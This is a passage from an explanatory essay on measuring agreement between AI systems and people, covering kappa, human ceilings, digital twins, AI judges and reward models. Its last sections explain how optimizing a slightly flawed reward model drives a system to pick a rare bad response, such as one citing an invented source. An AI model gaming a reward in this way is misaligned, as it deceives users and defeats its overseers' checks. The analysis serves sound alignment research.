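A company that wants to simulate a survey needs the AI to say "acceptable" in 60 percent of its answers if 60 percent of people do, because always giving the majority's answer would make the public look unanimous. The same behaviour would be strange in an adviser, since two people with the same problem could get opposite advice by chance. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't recommend it, and they consider how best to handle real disagreement an open question. They worry that one model advising millions of people could push them all in the same direction.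 Russo and colleagues suggest a single reply that sets out several moral perspectives. An AI would get no credit for such a reply under either an agreement rate or a comparison of yes-and-no shares.

Sometimes the disagreement is between groups. If 90 percent of younger people and 30 percent of older people call the action acceptable, and the groups are the same size, the overall share is 60 percent, which describes neither group. An AI that has to speak for older people should usually say "not acceptable", even though most people overall call the action acceptable.

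A large difference between a model's spread of answers and people's is therefore a fault in a survey simulator, but not necessarily in an adviser or moderator.

### The human ceiling

The *human ceiling* is how well one person's answers predict other people's. Researchers use it to judge how much agreement they can reasonably expect from an AI. For a single yes-or-no question, the earlier formula for chance agreement gives the rate at which two randomly chosen people agree if both base rates are set to the share of people who give the more common answer. An AI that always gives the more common answer matches a randomly chosen person at a rate equal to that share.

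| People who give the more common answer | Two people agree | The majority's answer matches a random person |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |

This AI's agreement rate falls from 95 to 60 percent as the questions become more contested, even though it always sides with the majority. The rate falls because people disagree more with each other, not because the AI is less aligned with them. The AI also scores above the human ceiling in every row, so "ceiling" is a misleading name.

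In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to speech. Native Japanese speakers heard two recordings of the same Japanese sentence, compared them with an English original, and chose the better one. Most comparisons had three listeners, so every listener matched the majority when the vote was 3–0, and two out of three did when it was 2–1.

| | Unanimous listeners | Split listeners |
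|---|---|---|
| One listener and the majority | 100% | 66.7% |
| Best AI judge and the majority | 85.9% | 56.9% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% |

The AI's score is 29 points lower on the split comparisons than on the unanimous ones, and the human figure is 33 points lower, so the gap between them is slightly smaller on the split comparisons. This doesn't prove that the AI judged those comparisons well, because its score on them was only 42 percent of the way from a coin flip to the human figure, compared with 72 percent on the unanimous ones.

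Huo and colleagues call the human figure a reference and not an upper limit, and warn that it doesn't excuse a model's mistakes. An AI could match the majority on every 2–1 comparison. The figure also slightly overstates how often people agree with the majority, because each listener's own vote helps decide it. Leaving that vote out would understate their agreement, since removing one of the two majority voters leaves a tie.

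With so few voters, the majority's verdict is unreliable. If 55 percent of all listeners would prefer the first recording, a majority of three random listeners will pick the second about 43 percent of the time. An AI that always picked the recording most listeners prefer would then match the panel's verdict only about 57 percent of the time. Even a unanimous verdict is weak evidence of consensus, because three people drawn at random from an evenly divided population will all agree a quarter of the time.

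On the items where an AI does worst, the human ceiling can be even lower than the AI's score. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models label texts from 14 political science studies and labelled the same texts themselves. The tasks involved classification rather than preference, but the arithmetic is the same. The researchers set aside one person's labels and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven tasks with the more reliable human labels, the models matched the person set aside about 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed and 66 percent when they didn't. In the other seven, the figures were 81 and 65 percent.

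When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the third. People must therefore score 50 percent on these texts, which is lower than the models' 65 or 66 percent. The third person is always in the 2–1 majority, so the models' score measures how often they agree with that majority.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

When the target is the spread of answers, researchers need a measure that compares all the shares at once. One of the simplest is the *total variation distance*. If $p_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the AI's share, it is

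$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

This is the share of the AI's answers that would have to change to reproduce the human distribution. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, turn it into a score by comparing the AI with a guesser that gives every answer equally often:

$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{AI}}}{d_{\text{guesser}}}\right)$$

Suppose 50 percent of people answer yes to a question, 30 percent no and 20 percent "unsure".

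| | Yes | No | Unsure | Chance of matching a random person | Distance from people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | −200 |
| Similar spread | 40% | 35% | 25% | 35.5% | 0.10 | 40 |
| Equal guesser | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.17 | 0 |
| Exact human spread | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% | 0.00 | 100 |

For the AI with a similar spread, the distance is half of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10. The AI that always says yes has the highest agreement rate but the worst score. Even an AI that reproduced the human spread perfectly would match a random person only 38 percent of the time. Agreement rates and distribution measures therefore reward different behaviour, and an AI can't do as well as possible on both unless people are unanimous or evenly divided. (SimBench divides by the guesser's average distance over a whole dataset, since the formula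 breaks down when people divide exactly evenly.)

Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers. If everyone strongly agrees with a statement, an AI that always chooses "agree" is as far from people as one that always chooses "strongly disagree". The *Wasserstein distance* also counts how far apart the answers are, so on a five-point scale the first AI is one step away and the second is four. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) treats either distance as reasonable for an AI's developers to minimize. But the choice of measure can change how good a model looks. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), the same answers appear consistently closer to human experts' answers under Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure, than under a score based on the chi-square statistic.

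Comparisons of this kind spread after 2023. That year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,506 questions in American polls, and Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models with survey answers across cultures. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) recounts that OpinionQA revealed large differences between models and the American public on contentious issues. The paper found something similar when models chose between patients who needed a kidney. Models could look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

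SimBench combines OpinionQA with 19 other datasets, from moral dilemmas to economic games, with participants from more than 130 countries. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100. Ten models scored below zero, meaning that predicting an equal split across the answer options would have been more accurate. Stronger models have come out since, but one finding about training may well still apply. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved scores on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, which helps models follow the task but also concentrates their answers on fewer options.

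In SimBench, tuned models estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer. Russo and colleagues asked the model for its own verdict many times. An AI could do well on the first test and badly on the second if it estimated the split accurately but gave the same verdict every time.

Matching an average is easier than matching a distribution. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose how many packs of instant noodles to buy under different conditions. Some models came close to the average number of packs, but no model reproduced the distribution better than a baseline that used the overall human distribution for every condition.

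### The right spread from the wrong people

An AI can match the overall spread of answers and still be wrong about every person. Suppose it simulates 100 particular people, 50 of whom say yes and 50 no, and gets every answer backwards. It still produces 50 yeses and 50 noes, so its distance from people is zero even though its agreement rate with them is also zero. The same can happen with groups. If an AI assigned the older people's 30 percent to the young and the young people's 90 percent to the old, the overall figure would still be 60 percent.

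An AI with no view can also match the human spread of answers perfectly. If people divide evenly between two answers, an AI that ignores the question and flips a coin will reproduce that spread.

Some evidence suggests that matching the spread of human scores does little to fix an AI judge's individual judgments. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges use a narrower range of scores than people do. On one dataset, the typical judge covered less than half the human spread. Stretching the judges' scores to fit the human distribution hardly changed how well they followed people's scores from item to item. Huo and colleagues likewise point out that a judge can declare ties as often as people do without declaring them on the same comparisons.

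Breaking the results down by group is a partial check. Hu and colleagues did this for groups defined by characteristics such as age, and found that models had particular trouble with religious and ideological groups. But a model that matches each group overall could still misjudge the individuals in it.

### Discarding the ambiguous items

Many datasets contain few contested items because their makers removed them. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) built training data for a model that scores grammar corrections. They had three language models compare pairs of corrections and kept only the pairs on which all three chose the same correction.

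They tested this filter on pairs with existing human judgments. The majority vote of the three models matched people on 79.0 percent of all pairs and 83.1 percent of those on which the models were unanimous, while kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.66. The improvement came entirely from leaving out pairs, since no model changed an answer.

Four people also judged 50 of the pairs that the filter kept and 50 that it discarded.

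| | Models unanimous | Models split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 50 | 50 |
| At least three of the four people agreed | 31 | 19 |
| The models' choice matched those people | 24 of 31 (77%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |

The pairs that divided the models tended to divide people too. The models also seem to match people less well on those pairs (58 percent, compared with 77 percent), but the samples are very small, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Both percentages exclude the 50 pairs on which the people reached no consensus, so they don't measure how the models handle the most contested pairs.

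Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) filtered in the opposite direction in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses and selected the 23 percent on which at least a third of the models with a clear preference chose the less popular response. The models agreed with each other 74.0 percent of the time on all pairs and 49.8 percent on the selected pairs. If every pair counts equally, discarding the selected pairs would have raised agreement to about 81 percent. The same models could therefore appear to agree half or four fifths of the time, depending on which pairs the researchers kept.

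Like leaving out ties, removing ambiguous pairs makes more sense for training a model than for testing whether it shares people's preferences. Some test items should still be removed, or at least rewritten, because people disagree only about what the question means. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one of their tasks, the chance-corrected agreement between the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The three had developed the new instructions themselves, which probably helped, but most of the recent models also agreed with them more after the change.

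Other disagreements would remain even with the clearest wording. On the pairs that divided the models most, Cao and colleagues found that two models agreed 84.3 percent of the time about specific qualities, such as which response was clearer or more detailed. Seven people who judged 21 selected cases agreed on such qualities 92.8 percent of the time, but agreed on which response was better only 57.6 percent of the time. They mostly saw the same differences but disagreed about which ones mattered, so a test that discards such cases loses direct evidence of what people prefer.

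## Does agreement with people in general show agreement with any one person?

An AI that books hotels or answers messages for someone has to match that person's tastes, which may be unusual. A high rate of agreement with people in general is weak evidence that it can, because much of the agreement between any two people is about things nearly everyone agrees on, and kappa doesn't remove this shared agreement.

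### Two strangers with a kappa of 0.64

Suppose 90 percent of people say yes to half the questions on a test, and 10 percent say yes to the other half. On any question, two people drawn at random agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. Each says yes about half the time overall, so the agreement expected by chance is 50 percent and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.64. Landis and Koch would call that "substantial", even though the two people share only the preferences that people in general share. An AI that always gives the majority's answer matches a person on 90 percent of questions, with a kappa of 0.80, without having any information about that person.

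Kappa uses one base rate per judge for the whole test. When both strangers say yes to a question that most people say yes to, kappa counts this as agreement beyond chance. The remedy is to work out the expected agreement for each item separately. If $p_i$ is the share of people who say yes to item $i$, two random people agree on that item with probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$. The average over $n$ items is

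$$P_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\right] = \bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average share of yeses and $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is how much that share varies between items. The first two terms are kappa's baseline for judges with equal base rates. The last is the agreement that kappa misses. In the example the shares are all 0.4 away from their average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.16 and the baseline is 0.50 + 0.32, or 0.82. The strangers now score zero.

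For an AI, the item-by-item baseline is how often its answers for one person match those of another person chosen at random. The AI that always sides with the majority matches everyone 90 percent of the time, so its baseline is also 90 percent and it scores zero too. An AI that tailors its answers to each person, matching the intended person 95 percent of the time and other people 82 percent, scores (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.72.

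Rewording a question so that yes becomes no doesn't change this baseline, though it could greatly change the kappas of the three AIs in the thousand-question test. But like kappa on the test of atrocities, the baseline gives an AI no credit for agreeing on questions where everyone agrees.

Researchers can also estimate such a baseline by shuffling real data. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* compares the career interests of parents and children. To measure how similar unrelated people are, it pairs each child with a mother and a father from other families, and repeats this 1,000 times. It always uses parents of children of the same sex, so the baseline includes any similarity that comes from typical differences between the sexes.

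### When two models agree because both are right

Two AI models that answer exam questions correctly will agree, whatever else they have in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose an index that removes this agreement, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is

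$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ of question $x$. Using probabilities avoids treating two models as opposites when one leans 51 to 49 towards an answer and the other 49 to 51. The expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \frac{1}{k_x - 1}$$

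Here $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and $k_x$ is the number of options. The first term covers cases where both are right. The second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. Then

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each get 90 percent of four-option questions right, always answer with full confidence, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 81.3 percent of questions (0.81 + 0.01/3). If the right answer is equally often A, B, C or D, kappa is about 0.75, but CAPA is zero. If the models made exactly the same mistakes, CAPA would be 1.

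Goel and colleagues' main result is that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. CAPA assumes that every question is equally hard, so some of the similarity could come from questions that are hard for all models, or from tempting wrong options. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend.

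The similarity matters when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. After they controlled for the models' actual accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41). High marks from an AI judge may therefore partly reflect shared mistakes.

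CAPA needs an answer key, and questions of preference don't have one. For those questions, the share of people who give each answer has to replace the key.

### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

Correlations across items have the same problem as kappa. In the first example, the two strangers' answers correlate at 0.64. The majority-following AI's answers correlate at 0.80 with one person's answers and at 1.0 with the percentages of people who say yes. Averaging people's answers removes the differences between them, so the correlation of 1.0 is the least informative about individuals.

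In a well-known early study of this kind, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate how moral or immoral 464 actions were, after showing it 16 examples. The actions came from five published papers and ranged from rescuing someone from an oncoming car to taking another driver's parking space or shouting at a waiter. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings.

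This was impressive for a 2023 model. It means GPT-3.5 could put a wide range of actions in almost the same order as people do on average, with roughly proportional gaps between them. But a correlation doesn't reflect constant differences, so GPT-3.5 could have been harsher than people by the same amount on every action and scored just as well. The correlation also depends on how varied the actions are. Suppose the average human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.66, which gives a correlation of 0.95. If a researcher kept only actions of similar seriousness, reducing the standard deviation of the human averages to 0.5, errors of the same size would lower the correlation to about 0.6.

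GPT-3.5's high correlation with people's average ratings doesn't show whether it would agree with a particular person about a particular action. Its ratings also had correlations above 0.93 with the averages for men, women and different age groups, which is possible only because those averages are much alike. Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote", noted that a language model can act as only a single participant, and wrote that such models capture average judgments better than variation. They also found exceptions to the agreement where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't.

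Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s, when they studied how well people judge one another's personalities. Lee Cronbach pointed out that a judge can describe someone fairly accurately just by describing a typical person. He called this "stereotype accuracy". According to *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015), his critique all but ended this line of research for decades, although simple corrections were available. The usual correction subtracts the average score on each trait before comparing two descriptions, which leaves only how the person differs from others.

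The correction makes a large difference even for people who know each other well. *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others* reports an average correlation of 0.47 between people's descriptions of their own personalities and their mothers' descriptions of them. Removing the part that reflects a typical personality lowered the correlation to 0.29. For friends' descriptions, it fell from 0.41 to 0.23.

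### Digital twins

A *digital twin*, in this research, is a language model that is given information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Two early studies reported promising results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people and found that the twins reproduced participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported 88 percent for twins built from over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions.

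In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, then invited the same Americans to 19 new studies. 1,784 people took part, and the studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. The twins, built with GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

Their accuracy measure is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. This correlation is high only if the twins of people who gave higher answers also tend to give higher answers.

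| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 looks respectable until one sees that a model with no information about the person gets 0.734. The 500 answers removed only about 5 percent of the error that remained. They improved accuracy over demographic facts by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation rose more, but 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for about 4 percent of the variation between people on a typical outcome. (The model that knew nothing about the person has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

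Accuracy can stay the same while correlation improves, because accuracy measures how close each prediction is to a person's answer and correlation measures whether the predictions track differences between people. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their digital twins both answer 3, each is one point off. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but they now correctly show which person feels less in control. For this rating, giving the twins the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

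Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin that gave only the answers that people in general give would do well on that measure, as the majority-following AI does. A later version of their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), reports correlations across people as well as within each person.

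### Does a twin beat the average answer?

Several studies from 2026 compare twins with predictions that ignore the individual. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) test the simplest of these on four public datasets. They predict that each person will give the average of other people's answers to the question.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation between people that the model explains |
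|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Toubia and colleagues' survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate every time. For the last column, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then squared the correlation between the two differences. This is the item-by-item baseline in another form. If the average rating of a film is 6 and someone gives it a 9, a model gets credit only for predicting that this person likes the film more than others do.

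The average answer has an unfair advantage as a predictor because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the model doesn't have. A model could still be useful for a question nobody has asked before. But the comparison shows that an accuracy of about 75 is possible without any information about the individual. In Peng and colleagues' study, the model that was given no information about the person supports the same conclusion without that advantage.

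It also explains why the two studies of the same twins seemed to disagree. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia's test, the twins were 89 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, and the average answer was 93 percent as accurate. The twins still captured a little about each person that the average missed. When they randomly gave each person someone else's twin in the 19 studies, the explained variation fell from 4.4 percent to almost nothing.

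People's inconsistency is only part of the reason the twins predicted individuals poorly. Participants in Toubia's survey answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Stable differences accounted for 61 percent of the variation between people on a question, and the other 39 percent was noise that no model could predict. The twins explained 5.3 percent of the variation, less than a tenth of what a model could have explained.

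Most of the stable part (54.8 percentage points) was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but musicals less. Only 6.4 points came from some people giving higher answers to everything. People's own earlier answers captured 58 percent of the question-specific part, and the twins captured about 10 percent.

The twins seem to have done poorly partly because they didn't use all the information they had. An ordinary regression on the same personal records explained 15.4 percent of the variation in Toubia's survey, although it was also fitted to other people's answers to each question. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) corrects twins' predictions with real answers to other questions, and its best method improved the correlation for all thirteen ways of building twins it tested. The weakest correlation rose from 0.058 to 0.299. Changing the model helped less. GPT-5 and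 Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 in the 19 studies, though stronger models have come out since.

Training GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers increased the spread of its predictions from 63 percent of the human spread to 93 percent. But the model assigned that variation to the wrong people, and it captured less of the question-specific part of people's answers than it had before the training.

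Simple demographic predictions are also hard to beat. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, predict a person's survey answers from age, sex, education and similar facts. They compared these predictions with a table of the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. On American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and the best model tied with it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 39 percent of the time and the best model 28 percent. Yet when the models estimated percentages for each answer, their estimates for the American population as a whole were close to the real percentages.

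The models also exaggerated how much group membership matters. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Giving the models more information about each person may not fix this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an analysis of Toubia's twins in which a few facts about people predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the people's own answers.

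A model that is fairly accurate on average can be much less accurate for people with unusual traits. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had older models read 125 people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, but its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of participants and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical participant scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model could do well on average by assuming that everyone is open. Two small models that read no posts had an average error of 0.47, slightly lower than GPT-4's.

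### Should an AI judge learn from one expert or from all of them?

When experts have different standards, a developer has to choose between matching their combined judgment and matching one expert's. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, using about 300 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. Experts with at least five years in the relevant field scored the ideas on six criteria, using written definitions of each score.

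The experts often agreed no better than chance. For ideas based on language-technology patents, Krippendorff's alpha was lowest on whether users need the product (−0.23) and highest on market size (0.48). For those based on materials chemistry, it was lowest on technical validity (−0.28) and highest on innovativeness (0.46).

Hirota and colleagues argue that this reflects different standards more than noise, partly because the experts agreed more about which ideas were above average. They measured that agreement by dividing the number of ideas that both experts rated above their own median by the number that at least one expert rated above their own median. But this index isn't corrected for chance. If each expert picked half the ideas at random, about a quarter of the ideas would be picked by both and three quarters by at least one, for a score of about 0.33. Some of the reported scores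 are close to that, although one is 0.71.

Their experiment with AI judges is better evidence. An *aggregate judge* received examples of how other experts had scored ideas, and a *personalized judge* received examples from the expert whose scores it had to match. All the examples came from different patents than the idea being scored. The table gives each GPT-5 mini judge's alpha with that expert.

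| Criterion | Aggregate judge | Personalized judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.083 | 0.084 |
| Technical validity | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Innovativeness | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.028 | −0.119 |
| User need | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Market size | 0.048 | 0.257 |

The personalized judge did much better on user need and market size, slightly worse on competitive advantage, and no better on innovativeness. Four models from the Qwen3 family also mostly did better with the expert's own examples.

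Some of this gain could come from learning how strict an expert is. In one case, an expert and the personalized judge both gave an idea about medical records 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The aggregate judge gave it a 4, although both judges described the idea in similar terms. But strictness can't explain all of the gain. When Hirota and colleagues looked only at which ideas fell in the top half of an expert's own scores, the personalized judge's choices overlapped with the expert's more than the aggregate judge's did on four of the six criteria. On technical validity, the overlap was 46 percent for the aggregate judge and 62 percent for the personalized judge, compared with about 50 percent for random choices.

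Personal examples may have helped here because they were close to the task. The judges saw how an expert had scored other ideas on the same criterion, while the digital twins mostly predicted answers to new questions from personality tests and demographic facts. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Toubia's survey. The twins captured 13.4 percent of the variation between people in their support for particular policies, but only 0.4 percent on the other questions. An AI will probably learn someone's taste in business ideas better from a few ideas they have scored than from a description of their personality.

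## Can an AI give the same answers and still want different things?

An AI that gives the same answers as people on a test may have reached them differently, and the difference can appear when it gets a new question or has to act. The most direct way to look for such differences is to ask people and AIs for their reasons.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Machidon and colleagues took 500 items from ETHICS, an existing dataset of moral judgments, with 100 from each of five domains. The common-sense morality items are about whether an action is wrong, and the deontology (ethics of duty) items are about whether an excuse gets someone out of a duty. The justice items are about whether an expectation is reasonable, the utilitarian items about which of two options is better overall, and the virtue items about whether someone shows a particular trait. In the first three domains, people and models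 also picked reasons from fixed lists, such as harm, dishonesty and breaking a promise.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of the human labels on 88 to 89 percent of items, and two people matched each other on 88 percent. The models' kappa with the human majority was about 0.85, compared with 0.755 among people, but these two figures aren't comparable. They imply chance agreement of about 22 percent for the models and 51 percent for people, although every item had two possible answers. The lower rate probably comes from pooling the five domains, which treats answers from one domain as possible in another, such as "option A" for a question about an excuse. With chance agreement of 50 percent, the best model's kappa would be 0.78.

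Agreement on reasons was much lower. The first two rows of this table show the number of principles both judges picked, divided by the number at least one of them picked. The other two rows show agreement rates.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, common-sense morality | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, deontology | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
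| What is wrong or right with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is reasonable or not | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

A person and a model share fewer reasons than two people do, but the gap is small, and in deontology it is only 0.03. People who agree that something is wrong often disagree about why, so a model is not unusual if its reasons differ from a particular person's.

The stronger evidence is that the models differ from people in a consistent direction. In deontology, people most often marked an excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9 percent of answers), while the leading models most often marked it as morally wrong (57.0 percent). In one item, a driver who should pay at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." People and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. In common-sense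 morality, the leading models cited disrespect more often than people did (25.7 percent of mentions versus 18.4 percent) and cited dishonesty and broken promises less often.

Some of this may come from how the models read the form. The stolen car is both irrelevant to the toll and morally wrong, and the form allowed only one answer. The five people who labelled the items also had similar Central European backgrounds, so they can't represent people in general. But in some cases a different standard also changed the verdict. In one item, a seller says he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, and the leading models didn't. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the models required a more formal entitlement.

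The agreement rate was a poor predictor of how far a model's reasons differed from people's. Claude and Gemini had nearly the same rate (88.9 and 88.7 percent), but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the human one.

### Do stated reasons show what drives an answer?

Machidon and colleagues don't treat a model's stated reasons as evidence of how it reached its answer, because a plausible explanation can have little to do with what determined the output. Comparing stated reasons is still useful if users receive the explanations too. A researcher can also infer a model's priorities from its choices.

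Cao and colleagues did this with the 21 models that compared pairs of responses. Each model judged which response had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail, and which was better overall. The researchers then fitted the weights on those qualities that best predicted each model's overall choices. Each model's weights were nearly the same when fitted separately on two halves of the data (reliability of 0.91 or higher), but the weights of different models had an average correlation of only 0.61. Even when two models gave clear verdicts on at least 20 of the same qualities and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time.

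In one experiment, researchers told a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which six qualities to consider when choosing between responses. Its agreement with the reference labels rose, but its fitted weights, which represent its priorities, moved further from the weights that best predict those labels. A developer who looked only at the agreement rate would have concluded that the model had moved closer to the standard.

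Such a mismatch can stay hidden on one dataset and show up on another. In one dataset that Cao and colleagues used, the longer response tended to win, and in another it tended to lose. A judge that simply favored longer responses would look well aligned on the first and badly aligned on the second.

Fitted weights describe a model's behaviour, not its internal computation, as Cao and colleagues point out. If two qualities nearly always occur together, the choices can't show which one the model responds to. To tell, someone would have to find or write responses that have one quality without the other.

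### How 99 percent agreement can lead to the worst response

Different priorities do more damage when an AI acts on them than when it only answers test questions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. While A is available, the system chooses it, as the user would. If A becomes unavailable, the system chooses C, the user's last choice.

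The same thing can happen when the agreement rate is 99 percent. Suppose that ordinary responses to a prompt deserve ratings spread evenly from 0 to 10. One response in 200 is of a rare kind that deserves 0, such as a confident answer that cites an invented source. A reward model rates every ordinary response correctly but gives the rare kind 11. In 10,000 random comparisons, about 100 pair a rare response with an ordinary one, and the reward model gets all of these wrong and the other 9,900 right.

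A system trained only to maximize this score will give the rare bad response every time. Its *regret* is how much worse its choice is than the best one available, judged by the true preferences. Here the regret is 10 − 0 = 10, the highest possible. Testing the reward model on a million random comparisons wouldn't help, because it would still be right 99 percent of the time.

Weaker optimization does less harm. In *best-of-N sampling*, a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. This table shows the result for the same reward model.

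| Responses generated (N) | Chance of returning the bad kind | Average true rating | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5% | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 39% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1 | 9.9 |

A reward model helps a lot when it chooses among ten responses, because it is right about nearly all of them. But if there are a thousand, at least one is almost certain to be a bad response that it scores too highly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N sampling can deteriorate in this way once N, the number of responses, passes a threshold. The paper also reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as N increased.

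Developers often limit the damage by penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point during training. The penalty also limits how much the model can improve, so developers have to weigh that lost improvement against the errors the penalty prevents.

### How can a small average error allow a large regret?

Huang and colleagues show that the problem isn't confined to best-of-N sampling. They measure a reward model's error as the average squared difference between its scores and the true ones, taken over the responses that a base model would normally give. Call this $\varepsilon^2$. They then measure how well the base model covers the responses of an ideal policy $\pi^*$, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do. If $\pi_0$ is the base model, its *coverage coefficient* is

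$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$
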